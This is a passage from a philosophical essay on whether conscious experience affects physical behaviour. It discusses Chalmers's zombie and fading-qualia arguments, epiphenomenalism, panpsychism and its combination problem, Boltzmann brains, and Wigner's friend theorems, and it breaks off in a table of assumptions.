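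If experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron with a chip would remove a whole field of experience, and switching between the two would turn that experience on and off. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known basic law produces anything similar. Even in the weather, where small causes can have large effects, the change passes through intermediate values.

So the experience would have to fade. Chalmers calls the person halfway through the process Joe. Joe says the uniforms are bright red, but he experiences a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing head but feels only the mildest twinge. He is conscious and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, and he has no way to find out. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the robot was probably conscious all along.

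The argument makes the principle hard to deny, but Chalmers does not present it as a proof. The experiment with virtual-reality headsets showed that people can be badly wrong about how much colour they see, but those participants were looking elsewhere, whereas Joe would be wrong about what he was attending to. A more serious problem is that Chalmers accepts that Joe is logically possible. On his view, only a law of nature keeps people's judgements in line with their experiences. Someone who thinks that this law applies only to neurons should expect a half-silicon person's judgements not to match their experiences. Mogensen offers a different way to resist the argument, but it depends on an assumption about the holistic structure of conscious neural activity, and Mogensen calls this dependence its greatest weakness.

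Chalmers has a related argument that also covers swapped experiences. If a silicon brain sees blue where a person sees red, then somewhere in the series of replacements there must be two brains that have noticeably different experiences but differ in less than a tenth of their parts. Suppose one head contained both versions of the parts that differ, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the colour "dance" between red and blue, but the person would never notice, because their organisation would stay the same. This is harder to accept than Joe's slow decline because the change in what the person sees is so large.

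### The words "that hurts"

If physics is closed, the activity in the cook's nerves is enough to make the cook say "that hurts" and move the hand away from the pan, and L only adds the pain. Unless each action has two complete causes, the pain did nothing, and the view is a form of epiphenomenalism.

Chalmers agrees that this is counterintuitive but thinks no observation contradicts it. People regularly feel pain just before they pull back, so they believe that the pain makes them do it. If epiphenomenalism were true, they would have the same evidence and believe the same thing.

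Talk about experience itself is harder to explain. Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, does not dispute that physics is closed. He imagines his zombie twin at a computer, writing chapter after chapter about the mysteries of consciousness. Something physical must explain why the twin writes them, and the same explanation applies to Chalmers, whose body works in the same way. He calls this situation "at once delightful and disturbing", but not obviously fatal to his view.

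The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes this passage in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) and considers it a refutation of epiphenomenalism. One can trace a typed sentence about consciousness back through the fingers, the spinal cord and the motor cortex to the inner speech in which the philosopher first formed it, and every step also occurs in the zombie. Yudkowsky calls this physically closed part of the person the "outer Chalmers". It would write the same papers in a world without experience, where they would be false, so it has no good reason to write them in this one. If they are true here, that is "a separate and additional miracle". An epiphenomenalist has to posit experience, an unrelated physical explanation of why people talk about it, and a match between the two. Interactionists and physicalists have to posit only something that makes people talk about experience, so Yudkowsky concludes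 that both of their theories are more probable.

In terms of evidence, let R be the cook's report and s the cook's physical state. If physics is closed, then

p(R | s, pain) = p(R | s, no pain).

The report would not be evidence of pain for anyone who already knew s. Chalmers concedes something close to this when he says that an outside observer might have no more reason to think that he is conscious than that his zombie twin is. He denies only that the same applies to his own belief that he is conscious.

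Carroll argues that the zombie argument undermines itself. Suppose someone wonders whether they live in the world with experience or in its zombie duplicate. They look inward and conclude that their experiences are real, but a zombie would reach the same conclusion, or at least say that it had. Carroll infers that introspection is unreliable on this question, unless thoughts have nothing to do with what happens in the brain. If introspection is unreliable here, the argument loses its only reason to look beyond physicalism. Carroll compares the epiphenomenalist's idea of a person to a zombie carrying a sealed box of "mental stuff". If the zombie could look inside, what it learned would change its behaviour, which is impossible if physics is causally closed.

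### Knowledge without a cause

Chalmers replies that a person's pain need not cause their belief about it, because the pain is part of the belief. Philosophers call this direct relation to one's own experience acquaintance. If the cook is acquainted with the pain, there is no causal process between the pain and the belief that could go wrong, and having the pain justifies the belief. The zombie says the same words but has no pain, so its belief is different and lacks that justification. The cook's brain alone may have no justification, but Chalmers answers, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, that the question is whether the person is justified, and that there is more to a person than a brain.

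A commenter on Yudkowsky's post claimed that a zombie has no beliefs, so its words are only noises, like birdsong, and cannot be irrational. Another asked whether a zombie's remark that the sun will rise tomorrow would also be meaningless. That is hard to accept, because zombie astronomers would predict eclipses as well as conscious ones do.

Chalmers's own reply is more careful, and it answers Carroll if acquaintance exists. The cook and the zombie would then have different evidence, even though no instrument could detect the difference. But acquaintance covers only present experience. An hour later the pain has gone, so it can't be part of the cook's belief about it. Only a trace of nerve activity remains in the brain, and the zombie has the same trace.

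Acquaintance also does not explain why people's reports of their experiences are true. There are possible worlds with the same physical history as ours but different psychophysical laws, in which people say "that hurts" while feeling delight, or nothing. Chalmers admits that on the epiphenomenalist view, the match between reports and experience in our world looks like a "lucky coincidence". An epiphenomenalist could try to show that the laws that produce a match are the most natural ones, but Chalmers thinks the burden of proof is significant.

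One of Yudkowsky's commenters thought that no luck was involved, because a law of nature guarantees the match. On this view, the match is no more miraculous than the fact that the constants of physics allow life. But the law itself could have been different. The comparison also overlooks that if the psychophysical laws had been wrong, there would have been just as many people, with the wrong feelings, whereas if the constants had not allowed life, nobody would have been there to notice.

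In an online reply to Yudkowsky, Chalmers wrote that he accepts the possibility of zombies but does not prefer epiphenomenalism to interactionism or the Russellian view. He knew of no watertight argument against epiphenomenalism, but said that if Yudkowsky had found one, the zombie argument would lead to one of the other two views.

### Why injury hurts

Experience matches the body's needs as well as what people say. In 1879, William James argued that if experience had no effects, there would be no reason for it to fit what helps an animal survive. Injury hurts and eating is pleasant, but if feelings did nothing, eating could just as well have been painful. Kent considers this argument devastating for epiphenomenalism and restates it in terms of modern physics.

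Suppose a complete theory of physics describes everything matter does without mentioning consciousness. It then also describes how brains evolved, including which of our ancestors escaped from tigers. Those ancestors could have escaped just as nimbly while conscious of nothing, or only of "the fermion numbers of our patellae", roughly the number of certain particles in their kneecaps. Yet people mostly experience information they can use. Kent also finds it hard to understand how, under such a theory, people could describe their experiences, listen to themselves and find the description accurate.

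Pleasure and pain make the problem worse. An experience that did nothing might be expected to register facts neutrally, as many visual experiences nearly do. But food, drink and friendship are pleasant, while thirst, injury and rejection are unpleasant. Let σ be the operation that exchanges pleasure and pain, and apply it to the law L to get a new law:

L′(s) = σ(L(s)).

Under L′, the cook would enjoy the burn but still pull the hand away. The same animals would live and die under both laws, so natural selection could not favour L.

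Chalmers answers a simpler objection, that experience without effects could not have evolved. He argues that selection favours certain physical states, and psychophysical laws ensure that experience comes with them as a by-product. Given the right laws, this explains why animals with complex brains have complex experiences, but not why those laws hold rather than L′.

The size of this coincidence depends on the laws. If ten kinds of event, such as eating and injury, each had a pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached at random, the chance of all ten being right would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But a single law might attach pleasure to any brain state that makes an animal seek more of something, and pain to any state that makes it avoid something. Only one pairing would then have to be right, with a chance of 1 in 2. These numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest that an epiphenomenalist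 should look for a single law of this kind. Kent would still object that the laws need not have involved pleasure and pain at all. He thinks almost none of the simple laws one could imagine would give people the sense of controlling their behaviour to their own advantage, and he finds it entirely implausible that the actual laws just happen to do so.

James and Kent conclude that experience must affect matter, but Kent recognizes that this may not solve the problem. Equations in which conscious states act on neurons would work equally well if the state that pulls the hand away were called "pleasure" instead of "pain". He suggests that even a very slight effect of experience on matter might have allowed the sense of control and the physical mechanisms behind it to evolve together, but in 2016 he had no plausible conjecture about pleasure and pain. In a later essay, Kent again endorsed James's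 argument, calling an experience without effects "implausibly fine-tuned", but wrote that he was "still struggling" even to sketch a model in which experience has effects and its fit with survival makes sense.

This weakens the argument as a case for interactionism, though the coincidence is still a problem for epiphenomenalism. Interactionists could claim that pain, by its nature, makes whoever feels it try to escape. Relabelling the states in the equations would then describe something impossible, a pleasure that by its nature drives people away. But the claim about pain's nature is a substantial one, and equations for pain's effects would not establish it.

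Physicalists have a simpler answer. If pain is the state that injury causes and that makes people want to escape, it could not have accompanied eating as pleasure does. Natural selection favoured that state, so no extra law is needed to pair it with pain. Physicalists explain the cook's report in the same way. Carroll treats conscious states as higher-level descriptions with real causal roles. For example, knowing that someone is "conscious of being watched" helps to predict what they will do. On this view, the cook says "that hurts" because it hurts, and the physiologist's account describes the same cause in more detail.

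How much this explains depends on the kind of physicalism. Functionalists define pain by its role, so the match follows from their definition. Someone who identifies pain with a particular kind of nerve activity, whatever its role, can also say that pain causes the words, but cannot explain why that activity hurts rather than feels pleasant. Kent rejects both versions because he thinks the same material history could have come with different experiences, or with none. For someone who agrees with him, the fit between feeling and survival is a reason to look for a way that experience could help cause behaviour, either as the inner nature of matter or as something that changes what matter does.

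## Panpsychism and the inner nature of matter

Panpsychists hold that consciousness exists throughout nature, even in particles, where it would be extremely simple. Few of them think that a table made of such particles has a mind. Their best-known argument starts from an observation about physics that Bertrand Russell and the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington both made in the late 1920s. According to Mørch, it is unclear whether Russell fully accepted the view that now bears his name.

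### From what matter does to what it is

Physicists define mass and charge by what they do. Mass resists acceleration and attracts other masses, while charge attracts opposite charges and repels like ones. If two charged particles are a distance r apart, the electric force accelerates the first according to

m₁a₁ = kq₁q₂/r²,

where k is a constant. An experimenter can measure everything in this equation by watching how things move, but like the equation for quantum electrodynamics, it leaves open what charge is in itself. Even taking up space, which Descartes considered the essence of matter, comes down to keeping other things out, as Leibniz pointed out.

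Russell and Eddington thought that something must do all this, and that people know one example of it from the inside. A neuroscientist learns about the cook's brain from instrument readings, just as a geologist learns about a stone. But the cook also knows what it is like when that brain is in pain. Slightly condensed, Mørch's version of the argument is:

1. Physical properties are structural, meaning that they consist in relations and effects.
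2. Whatever has structural properties also has intrinsic ones, which characterise it independently of its relations to anything else.
3. Experience is intrinsic, and it is the only intrinsic property anyone knows.
4. People should not posit unknown properties where a known one could do the job.
5. Therefore, experience is the intrinsic nature of matter.

The conclusion is Russellian panpsychism. Many philosophers find it attractive because it may solve two problems. It allows that nobody could deduce the cook's pain from structure and dynamics, while still letting experience help move the cook's hand, because experience is what has the structure.

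Functionalists reject premise 3 because they think pain is a causal role. Ontic structural realists reject premise 2, holding that the world consists only of structure, with nothing further that has the structure. Panpsychists reply that the physical world would then be no different from a mathematical object with the same form. The physicist Max Tegmark accepts that consequence, but most structural realists answer that physical relations, unlike mathematical ones, are causal. Panpsychists then ask what causal power is, and some argue that people know it only from their own experience of acting and being motivated. A physicalist can reasonably answer that it is enough to know what a power does.

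Premise 4 looks weaker. Astronomers posited dark matter because no known kind of matter fitted their observations, so the premise applies only if experience could do what charge does. Nobody has shown how a feeling could make particles repel each other. All known cases of experience also come from brains, which are a tiny and unusual sample of matter. David Lewis and Rae Langton concluded more cautiously that matter has an intrinsic nature but people will never know what it is.

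Panprotopsychists take a position between these two. They hold that the intrinsic properties of particles are protophenomenal: there is nothing it is like to have them, but they constitute experience when combined in the right way. This avoids attributing feelings to electrons. But if these properties are unknown, premise 4 no longer supports their view, and it is hard to judge whether the properties could produce experience at all. Panqualityists therefore describe them as qualities, such as redness, that can exist without anyone experiencing them. Some critics doubt that anyone can conceive of an unexperienced quality.

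### Could an electron be sad?

Carroll asks whether electrons that are physically alike could differ mentally, so that some were "happy" and others "sad". He argues that experiments rule this out, because in quantum field theory the number of states a particle can be in affects how often things happen to it. Electrons have two spin states, and their antiparticles, positrons, have two more. When a photon near an atomic nucleus turns into an electron and a positron, the rate is

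rate ∝ Σₛ |Aₛ|²,

with one term for each state s that the pair could be in. Suppose that electrons also had a mental label with two values, which made no difference to the electromagnetic force. Every term would then occur twice, and the rate would double. Physicists have measured rates like this far too precisely to have missed a factor of two. Chemistry would be different as well. No two electrons in an atom can be in exactly the same state, so the innermost shell holds only two, one for each spin, but it would hold four if electrons could also be happy or sad.

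Carroll sees two ways to avoid this problem. Mental states could be so unlike physical ones that physicists should not count them in the sum, but then someone has to explain what they are like. Alternatively, all electrons could have the same experience (Carroll supposes they are all happy). The physical state would then fix the mental one, so the mental link in his chain P → M → B would again add nothing to the prediction.

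In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff agrees that each basic physical property corresponds to one form of experience, but argues that the property is that experience. Charge, for example, is a form of experience, rather than something that causes or accompanies one. People call it "charge" because of what it does. Physicists therefore study the effects of experience without knowing it, much as someone could play chess without knowing what the pieces were made of. Carroll had also objected that an electron's charge never changes, whereas experiences do. Goff answers that human experience changes because brain processes do, and that a very simple mind could have the same experience forever.

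This reply answers the argument about scattering rates, because Goff adds no label for physicists to count. It also shows that Carroll's chain does not describe the panpsychist's view.

### Does the substrate get any credit?

Carroll returned to the argument in November 2021, after a long podcast debate with Goff and Frankish. He compares two worlds that obey the Core Theory. P-world is purely physical, and Ψ-world is fundamentally made of consciousness. People say and do the same things in both worlds, so consciousness does not help explain why they behave one way rather than another. Goff had objected that consciousness still causes all the behavior in Ψ-world.

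Carroll answers with an example of two identical coffee cups, one on a wooden table and one on an iron table. The iron does hold up its cup, but nobody would think that iron tables explain better than wooden ones why cups don't fall. Goff had compared consciousness to the hardware that runs a program. Carroll replies that if the program gives the same result on any hardware, the nature of the hardware did not influence the result. He concludes that consciousness does not get "any credit at all for our behavior in the world".

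Goff responded in December with *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll*. He readily accepted that consciousness underlies behaviour as a laptop's hardware underlies Microsoft Word, and thought this was as much of a causal role as anyone could want. Word can also run on other computers, but that does not make the laptop's hardware redundant. When a reader asked how behaviour would differ without consciousness, Goff replied that removing it from the actual universe ought to make a difference, and that Carroll was comparing different possible universes.

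Goff and Carroll are partly answering different questions. Goff is right that if matter is made of experience, then experience helps to produce everything that happens, including the words "that hurts". Carroll is right that this doesn't explain why the cook says those words and not "that tickles", because any other substrate with the same structure would have produced the same sentence. As another of Goff's readers points out, consciousness would be responsible for the existence of anything physical, but would have no special role in behaviour.

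Philosophers still dispute how anyone could know that the substrate is experience. The cook would give the same report whatever matter was in itself, so the report is no evidence for panpsychism over other views of matter's inner nature. Goff relies instead on each person's immediate awareness of experience, which he considers more certain than any empirical fact. Like Chalmers's appeal to acquaintance, this appeal may justify a person's belief that they are in pain without explaining why people's reports of pain are true.

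Panpsychists could avoid the problem by denying that the substrate is interchangeable. Mørch has proposed a "phenomenal powers view" of causation to explain why feelings fit their effects, as pain fits avoidance. If pain by its nature makes people avoid its source, something that felt different, or felt like nothing, could not have exactly the same effects, and the comparison with the tables fails. This seems to be the panpsychists' best answer to Carroll. It is fairly intuitive for pain, but much less so for an electron, where some feeling would have to produce a repulsion that falls with the square of the distance.

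### From small experiences to a person's

Goff himself calls a different objection, the combination problem, "the serious challenge for the panpsychist position" in Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Part of the Fabric of the Universe?* Even if every particle in a cook's brain feels something, it is unclear why the cook should also feel a burn.

William James raised the problem in the nineteenth century. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence and having each think hard about his own word. However closely the men stood together, nobody would be conscious of the whole sentence. Likewise, he argued, a hundred feelings packed together would remain separate, and a hundred-and-first feeling that belonged to the group would be "a totally new fact".

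Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, divides the problem into three. The first is how small subjects could combine into a single large one. The second is how a few basic qualities could yield every colour, smell and pain. Russellian panpsychists can expect only a few because physicists need only a handful of basic properties. The third is why experience isn't structured like the brain. If the experiences of particles are arranged as the particles are, their combination should be arranged like a brain, but the cook's experience contains a kitchen and a throbbing hand and nothing resembling billions of neurons.

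The problem is awkward for panpsychists because it resembles their own case against physicalism. Someone can apparently conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which every particle feels what it actually feels but no person feels anything. Anyone who rejected physicalism because zombies are conceivable will find it hard to dismiss this parallel argument. Chalmers thinks the corresponding argument about Mary is less persuasive. If she knew what it was like to be a quark or a photon, perhaps she could work out what red looks like, since nobody knows enough about such experiences to rule it out.

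Goff has suggested that a relation he calls phenomenal bonding joins small subjects into large ones. Physicists describe relations, such as distance, only by their structure, so relations too might have an inner nature, which could be two experiences being felt together. But all particles are related in space, so if distance were the bonding relation, half a rock and some of the air around it would share a mind. If A is bonded to C whenever A is bonded to B and B to C, the result could be a single subject the size of the universe. If not, there may be a huge number of overlapping subjects and none that matches a person. *Against Phenomenal Bonding* contends that the proposal also fails to answer the argument that no group of subjects could guarantee the existence of a further one.

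Emergent panpsychists hold that a law of nature makes the brain's particles produce a new subject, in addition to their own small experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* explains that this largely avoids the question of how subjects add up, because the cook's mind is as fundamental as an electron's and has no smaller minds as ingredients. But the experiences of the particles already account for every movement of the cook's tongue, so the cook's own pain has no movement left to cause, which is the difficulty epiphenomenalists face.

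Another proposal is that small experiences fuse, as drops of water merge into a larger drop. The small subjects cease to exist and the new one takes over their causal role, so the cook's pain is not redundant. However, the particles in a brain do not seem to disappear. Mørch suggests answering this objection with integrated information theory, a neuroscientific theory that measures how much a system constrains its own past and future states through the connections between its parts. The conscious systems are those that score higher than every system overlapping them, so a conscious brain would replace the minds of its particles. The theory is controversial, and it implies that two identical systems could differ in consciousness only because one was part of something larger.

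Quantum theory provides a better physical model of fusion. Two particles can share the entangled state

(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2,

in which their total spin is exactly zero although neither particle has a definite spin of its own. The pair has a property that does not follow from separate properties of its members. Describing n entangled spins takes 2ⁿ numbers, or 1,024 for only ten particles, so there is no shortage of new properties. Gambini (2025), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, argues that proto-subjects merge into one when they become entangled, and that this solves the combination problem. Gambini acknowledges that the proposal needs evidence of robust entanglement in the brain, linked to the firing of neurons. Chalmers doubts that brains contain anything so stable, and adds that the quantum state of a brain does not look any more like a kitchen and a sore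 hand than its neurons do. Gambini also lets experience influence which neurons fire, so this version does not simply leave physics as it is.

Panprotopsychists don't have to explain how subjects combine, because their particles are not subjects. But they must explain how a subject arises from particles that have no experience of their own. The philosopher Sam Coleman, a panqualityist, suggests that being aware of a quality is a matter of functional organisation. Since awareness is part of experience, this would bring back the functionalism that most of these philosophers reject.

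No solution has wide support. Panpsychists can fairly claim that explaining experience in terms of other experience is a smaller step than explaining it in terms of something that has none. But they recommended their view as a way to close the gap between matter and the cook's pain, and a gap remains between an electron's experience and the cook's.

### Starting from the whole universe

Cosmopsychists explain people's minds as parts or aspects of a single fundamental consciousness, that of the universe as a whole. Goff has argued that this makes human consciousness easier to explain. Others find it just as hard to see how one mind could contain many separate ones, each unaware of what the others feel, which is known as the decombination problem.

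Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, argues against Carroll that a conscious cosmos would require no change to the known laws and no violation of closure under them. Simpson uses Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions and the wave function ψ guides them. In the simplest case, particle number j has the velocity

vⱼ = (ħ/mⱼ) Im(∇ⱼψ/ψ),

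where ħ is a constant of nature, mⱼ is the particle's mass, Im takes the imaginary part of a complex number, and ∇ⱼψ is how ψ changes as particle j's position varies. The right-hand side depends on where every particle in the universe is at that moment. Simpson interprets ψ as representing a power of the whole cosmos to direct its particles, and suggests that this power is both mental and physical and aims at life and complexity.

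The claim about the laws is correct, because Simpson reinterprets the equation without altering it, but nothing in the equation indicates a mind. The evidence for a mind is supposed to come from fine-tuning, the fact that certain constants of physics need very precise values for life to be possible.

Simpson also presents Carroll with a trilemma about what laws are. If laws govern events, fine-tuning suggests a divine lawmaker. If laws only summarise events, which summaries count as laws depends partly on human standards of simplicity. If laws express the powers of things, those powers are directed towards ends, which may suggest a mind. Carroll can probably accept that laws are summaries. Physicists would then have some say in what to call a law, but the events would not depend on anybody's mind.

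Simpson leaves the decombination problem for later work. One idea is to add "local forms" that unify organisms and constrain how their particles move. It is not obvious that the particles would still move exactly as the original equation requires.

### A constraint on what the laws are about

Someone who proposes a psychophysical law adds a sentence to physics, and someone who changes the Born rule rewrites one. Russellian panpsychists want to do neither. They claim that the symbols m and q in the existing equations already stand for forms of experience. Their view limits what the laws can be about and leaves the form of the laws alone. Goff (2021), in *What physicists get wrong about consciousness*, accordingly presents panpsychism as a philosophical interpretation of physics and not as a rival scientific theory. (Goff also defends a version in which whole brains have causal powers of their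 own, but that would change what particles do.)

No measurement of a particle could count for or against this interpretation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects that panpsychism leads to no testable hypotheses and "doesn't really explain anything". The objection about testing applies equally to the claim that matter has no inner experience. More specifically, Scientific American reports, Seth objects that panpsychists cannot explain why people lose consciousness in dreamless sleep or under general anaesthesia. An anaesthetic doesn't change the charge of any electron in the cook's brain, so on this view the electrons go on feeling whatever they felt before, and only the way they combine can have changed.

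So whether panpsychists need new laws of nature depends on the combination problem. The existing laws are enough if the experiences of particles guarantee the cook's pain, as the arrangement of bricks guarantees a wall. But if combining many small experiences into one large one requires a further law, panpsychists need psychophysical laws just as dualists do.

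## Experience as a test of physical theories

Panpsychists use experience to say what matter is. Physicists and philosophers also use it to decide which physical theories anyone could have reason to believe. In *Why physics should care about the mind*, Ismael (2022) notes that physicists usually describe their evidence as pointer positions or marks on a photographic plate. Since this evidence ultimately comes from experience, she thinks physicists must eventually fit the people who have the experience into their theories.

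The constraint on knowledge turns this into an argument against certain theories. For a theory T, it runs as follows:

1. All evidence for T comes from observations, and every observation ends in someone's experience.
2. T implies that nobody has these experiences, or that the experiences are no guide to what happened.
3. So if T is true, nobody has evidence for T.
4. Therefore, nobody can be right about T and also have evidence for it.

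This argument does not show that T is false. If a notebook contains the sentence "a machine filled this notebook with random words", the sentence might be true, but finding it there is no reason to believe it.

A theory T can fail the test of experience in two ways. Let E be the experiences that people count as evidence. E supports T only if p(E | T) is greater than p(E | not T). If T implies that there are no experiences, then p(E | T) = 0, and anyone who has ever seen anything can reject T. If T implies that people's apparent memories are random, then E is possible but no more likely than any other set of memories. E then does not rule out T, but T's supporters can no longer use E as evidence for it.

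### Brains that form by chance

The best-known use of this test in cosmology concerns Boltzmann brains, named after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Particles in a settled, disordered state occasionally fall into order by chance. The probability of such a fluctuation is roughly

p ∝ exp(−ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the drop in entropy, a measure of disorder, and k is the constant from the gas equation. Large drops are exponentially rarer than small ones. Producing the cook's brain, complete with false memories of a kitchen, takes a far smaller drop than producing a planet on which cooks evolve. So a lone brain is much the likelier accident.

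Brains formed by random fluctuations matter only if the universe lasts long enough to produce many of them. Astronomers have found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and on the simplest explanation it will expand forever at a temperature slightly above absolute zero. Stars, and the ordinary observers who depend on them, last for a limited time. If fluctuations continue without end, almost every brain that seems to remember touching a hot pan will have formed by fluctuation, and most of these brains will fall apart immediately.

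Anyone who accepts this cosmology should apparently conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. But they accepted it because they remember learning about telescopes and exploding stars, and a Boltzmann brain's memories have nothing to do with real telescopes or stars. Carroll calls such a theory "cognitively unstable", because nobody can justifiably believe it if it is true. He therefore thinks cosmologists should reject any theory in which most observers are fluctuations.

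Cosmologists can dispute several of the steps. The argument assumes that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the brains in their state, which isn't obvious. Carroll and others have also argued that an empty universe in its settled quantum state would not fluctuate, because nothing in that state changes. And the expansion may not continue as the simplest explanation predicts. Kent mentions recent hints that dark energy, the supposed cause of the acceleration, varies over time and space. These replies are meant to show that the actual universe is not full of Boltzmann brains, so they don't help a theory that implies it is.

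### A result that nobody got

Quantum theory provides a stranger case. The philosopher David Albert asked what would follow if the Schrödinger equation were always true and physicists added nothing to it, neither collapse nor hidden particle positions. He called this the bare theory. Suppose an observer measures whether a particle's spin is up or down, and always gets it right when the spin has a definite value:

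|ready⟩|↑⟩ → |sees up⟩|↑⟩, and |ready⟩|↓⟩ → |sees down⟩|↓⟩.

The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that a sum of two starting states evolves into the sum of their two outcomes. If the particle starts in an equal superposition of up and down, the result is

(|sees up⟩|↑⟩ + |sees down⟩|↓⟩)/√2.

Under the usual rule for reading quantum states, a system has a definite property only if every part of its state has that property. So this observer has not definitely seen up and has not definitely seen down. Ismael points out that this conflicts with experience, in which observers always see a definite result.

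Albert noticed that the bare theory nevertheless predicts what the observer will say about the measurement. If asked, "Did you see one definite result, either up or down?", an observer who had seen up would say yes, and so would one who had seen down. Both parts of the state contain the answer "yes", so the observer definitely gives that answer. The observer sincerely reports seeing a definite result, although there is no particular result that they saw. If they measure the spin again, they will also report that the two results agreed.

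The bare theory avoids collapse by explaining only why people believe that measurements have results. Physicists accept quantum theory because of particular results, such as the proportion of particles with spin up, and in the bare theory those results do not exist. The philosopher Jeffrey Barrett concluded that the theory is empirically incoherent, since anyone who believed it would have to give up the records that supported it. Even the observer's "yes" is definite only if every part of the state contains an observer who made the measurement, and a universe that had always obeyed the bare theory would also contain parts in which the observer was asleep or had never been born.

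The bare theory implies a much deeper illusion than the one Frankish describes. Frankish thinks people are wrong about the nature of their experience, but he can still say that a cook who checked the pan with a thermometer registered 200°C and not 150°C. An observer in the bare theory has registered neither temperature.

### Goff's consciousness constraint

Goff's own test is that any adequate theory of reality must entail that at least some phenomenal concepts apply to something. Phenomenal concepts are the ones people use when they think about an experience in terms of how it feels. Relativity persuaded many philosophers to revise their concept of time, and neuroscience might lead them to revise their concept of free will. Goff thinks no discovery could lead them to revise the thought that there is something it is like to be them. People can still misjudge particular experiences, for instance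 by taking a red experience for an orange one.

He applies the test to wave function monism. On this view, a single point in the fundamental space represents a complete arrangement of particles. If two particles can be found at L₁ and L₂ but never at the same place, the field is zero at the points for "both at L₁" and "both at L₂", and non-zero at the points for "one at each". Nothing in this space corresponds to the distance between the two particles.

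A wave function monist might try to recover tables and bodies with the philosopher David Wallace's proposal that such objects are patterns in the wave function. Goff replies that a correspondence between patterns and objects is not enough. He compares a table to a party. If three people are dancing and drinking, there is a party, because a party requires only people enjoying themselves. Likewise, a table requires a table-shaped region that resists penetration, so that a cup placed on it doesn't fall. Particles arranged in ordinary space could guarantee such a region, but Goff thinks facts about the wave function can't, because they include no three-dimensional distances. In his view, someone could accept all those facts and still deny, without contradiction, that any region resists penetration.

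Alyssa Ney, a wave function monist, once suggested giving up the idea that evidence consists of objects in space. Gaining evidence would instead be a change in the state of the whole world, from one described by "theorists have constructed quantum theory" to one described by "theorists have acquired evidence" for it. Goff objects that people need grounds for a theory before they use it to reinterpret their evidence. Otherwise, a fundamentalist could assume that the Bible is the word of God and then find plenty of confirmation in it. But he agrees with Ney that nobody should decide in advance what physicists may discover about space. He therefore suggests that the evidence consists of experiences, or of whatever causes them, which would allow physicists to deny that tables exist but not that experience exists.

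Goff then asks whether wave function monists can account for experience, and finds difficulties with every approach. Functionalists define pain by its role between injury and avoidance, and a world without bodies contains neither. Identity theorists need the word "pain" to refer to some feature of the wave function, but the usual theories explain reference by causal links between people and their surroundings. Dualists could propose psychophysical laws for the wave function, but would struggle to explain how anyone perceives anything. Panpsychists could suppose that the wave function is in itself experience, but its structure resembles a person's experience even less than a brain's structure does. In the abstract of the published chapter, Goff concludes that wave function monism cannot be true.

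Goff's conclusion is stronger than his argument, as he partly recognises when he says he has no conclusive case that the gap between the wave function and ordinary objects can't be closed. His argument works only if the fundamental description must logically entail the everyday one. Carroll asks only for a map from the first to the second that gives the right predictions. By that standard, a pattern in the wave function that behaves in every way like a cook with a burnt hand is a cook with a burnt hand. A functionalist can also say that pain depends on how states cause one another, not on how many dimensions they occupy.

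### Wigner's friend

In 1961, the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a quantum system inside a sealed laboratory. The friend presumably sees one result. But if Wigner applies the Schrödinger equation to the whole laboratory from outside, he gets a superposition of a friend who saw one result and a friend who saw another. Wigner thought it absurd that his friend should be in "suspended animation" until someone asked. He concluded that the equation must fail for conscious beings. Others have developed this idea into theories in which consciousness causes the collapse of the superposition.

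Wigner's argument depended on what seemed absurd to him. In 2020, Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues replaced it with a theorem. Their scenario needs only three people, Charlie, Alice and Bob. Charlie is the friend in the sealed laboratory, Alice controls the laboratory from outside, and Bob is far away. In each run:

1. Charlie and Bob each receive one of a pair of entangled particles.
2. Charlie measures his particle and gets a result c, which is +1 or −1.
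3. Alice chooses at random between two actions. She either asks Charlie for his result and copies it, or reverses everything that happened in the laboratory, including Charlie's memory, and then measures his particle in a different way.
4. Bob chooses at random between two measurements of his own particle.

The theorem has two main assumptions. One is that an observed event is absolute, meaning that it simply happened, and not just relative to some observer or world. The other, Local Agency, is that a random choice is uncorrelated with relevant events outside its future light cone, the region that a light signal from the choice could reach. Let A₁ be Alice's result when she asks Charlie, A₂ her result when she reverses his measurement, and B₁ and B₂ the results of Bob's two measurements. Angle brackets denote averages over many runs. The assumptions imply that

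S = −⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ − 2 ≤ 0.

To prove that S is at most 0, let a, b₁ and b₂ be the averages of A₂, B₁ and B₂ over the runs in which Charlie got a particular result c. Local Agency implies that a does not depend on Bob's choice, that b₁ and b₂ do not depend on Alice's, and that c depends on neither. When Alice asks Charlie, A₁ = c, so the terms containing A₁ add up to c(b₂ − b₁), which is at most |b₂ − b₁|. If two quantities are each ±1 and have averages x and y, the average of their product is at least |x + y| − 1. The terms containing A₂ therefore add up to at most 2 − |a + b₁| − |a + b₂|. Since |b₂ − b₁| can't exceed |a + b₁| + |a + b₂|, the four terms together are at most 2, and S is at most 0.

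Quantum theory predicts that with suitable measurements each of the four terms equals 1/√2, which gives S = 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. The proof fails because it uses a value of c in every run, including those in which Alice has erased it. Bell's theorem about entangled particles requires a further assumption, for example that hidden variables fix the results of all measurements in advance. Here only Charlie's actual observation needs to have a definite result, so a violation would be harder to explain away.

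Bong and colleagues violated such inequalities in the laboratory, but their "friend" was the path of a single photon, which most people would not consider an observer.

### Making the friend think

Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, replace the vague notion of an observer with that of a thinker. They prove that six assumptions, four about the world and two about technology, cannot all be true. For each assumption, they identify an approach to quantum theory that rejects it.

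| Assumption | What it says | Who gives it up, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | A random choice is uncorrelated with relevant events outside its future light cone | Hidden-variable theories such as Bohmian mechanics: a choice can affect distant particles at once |
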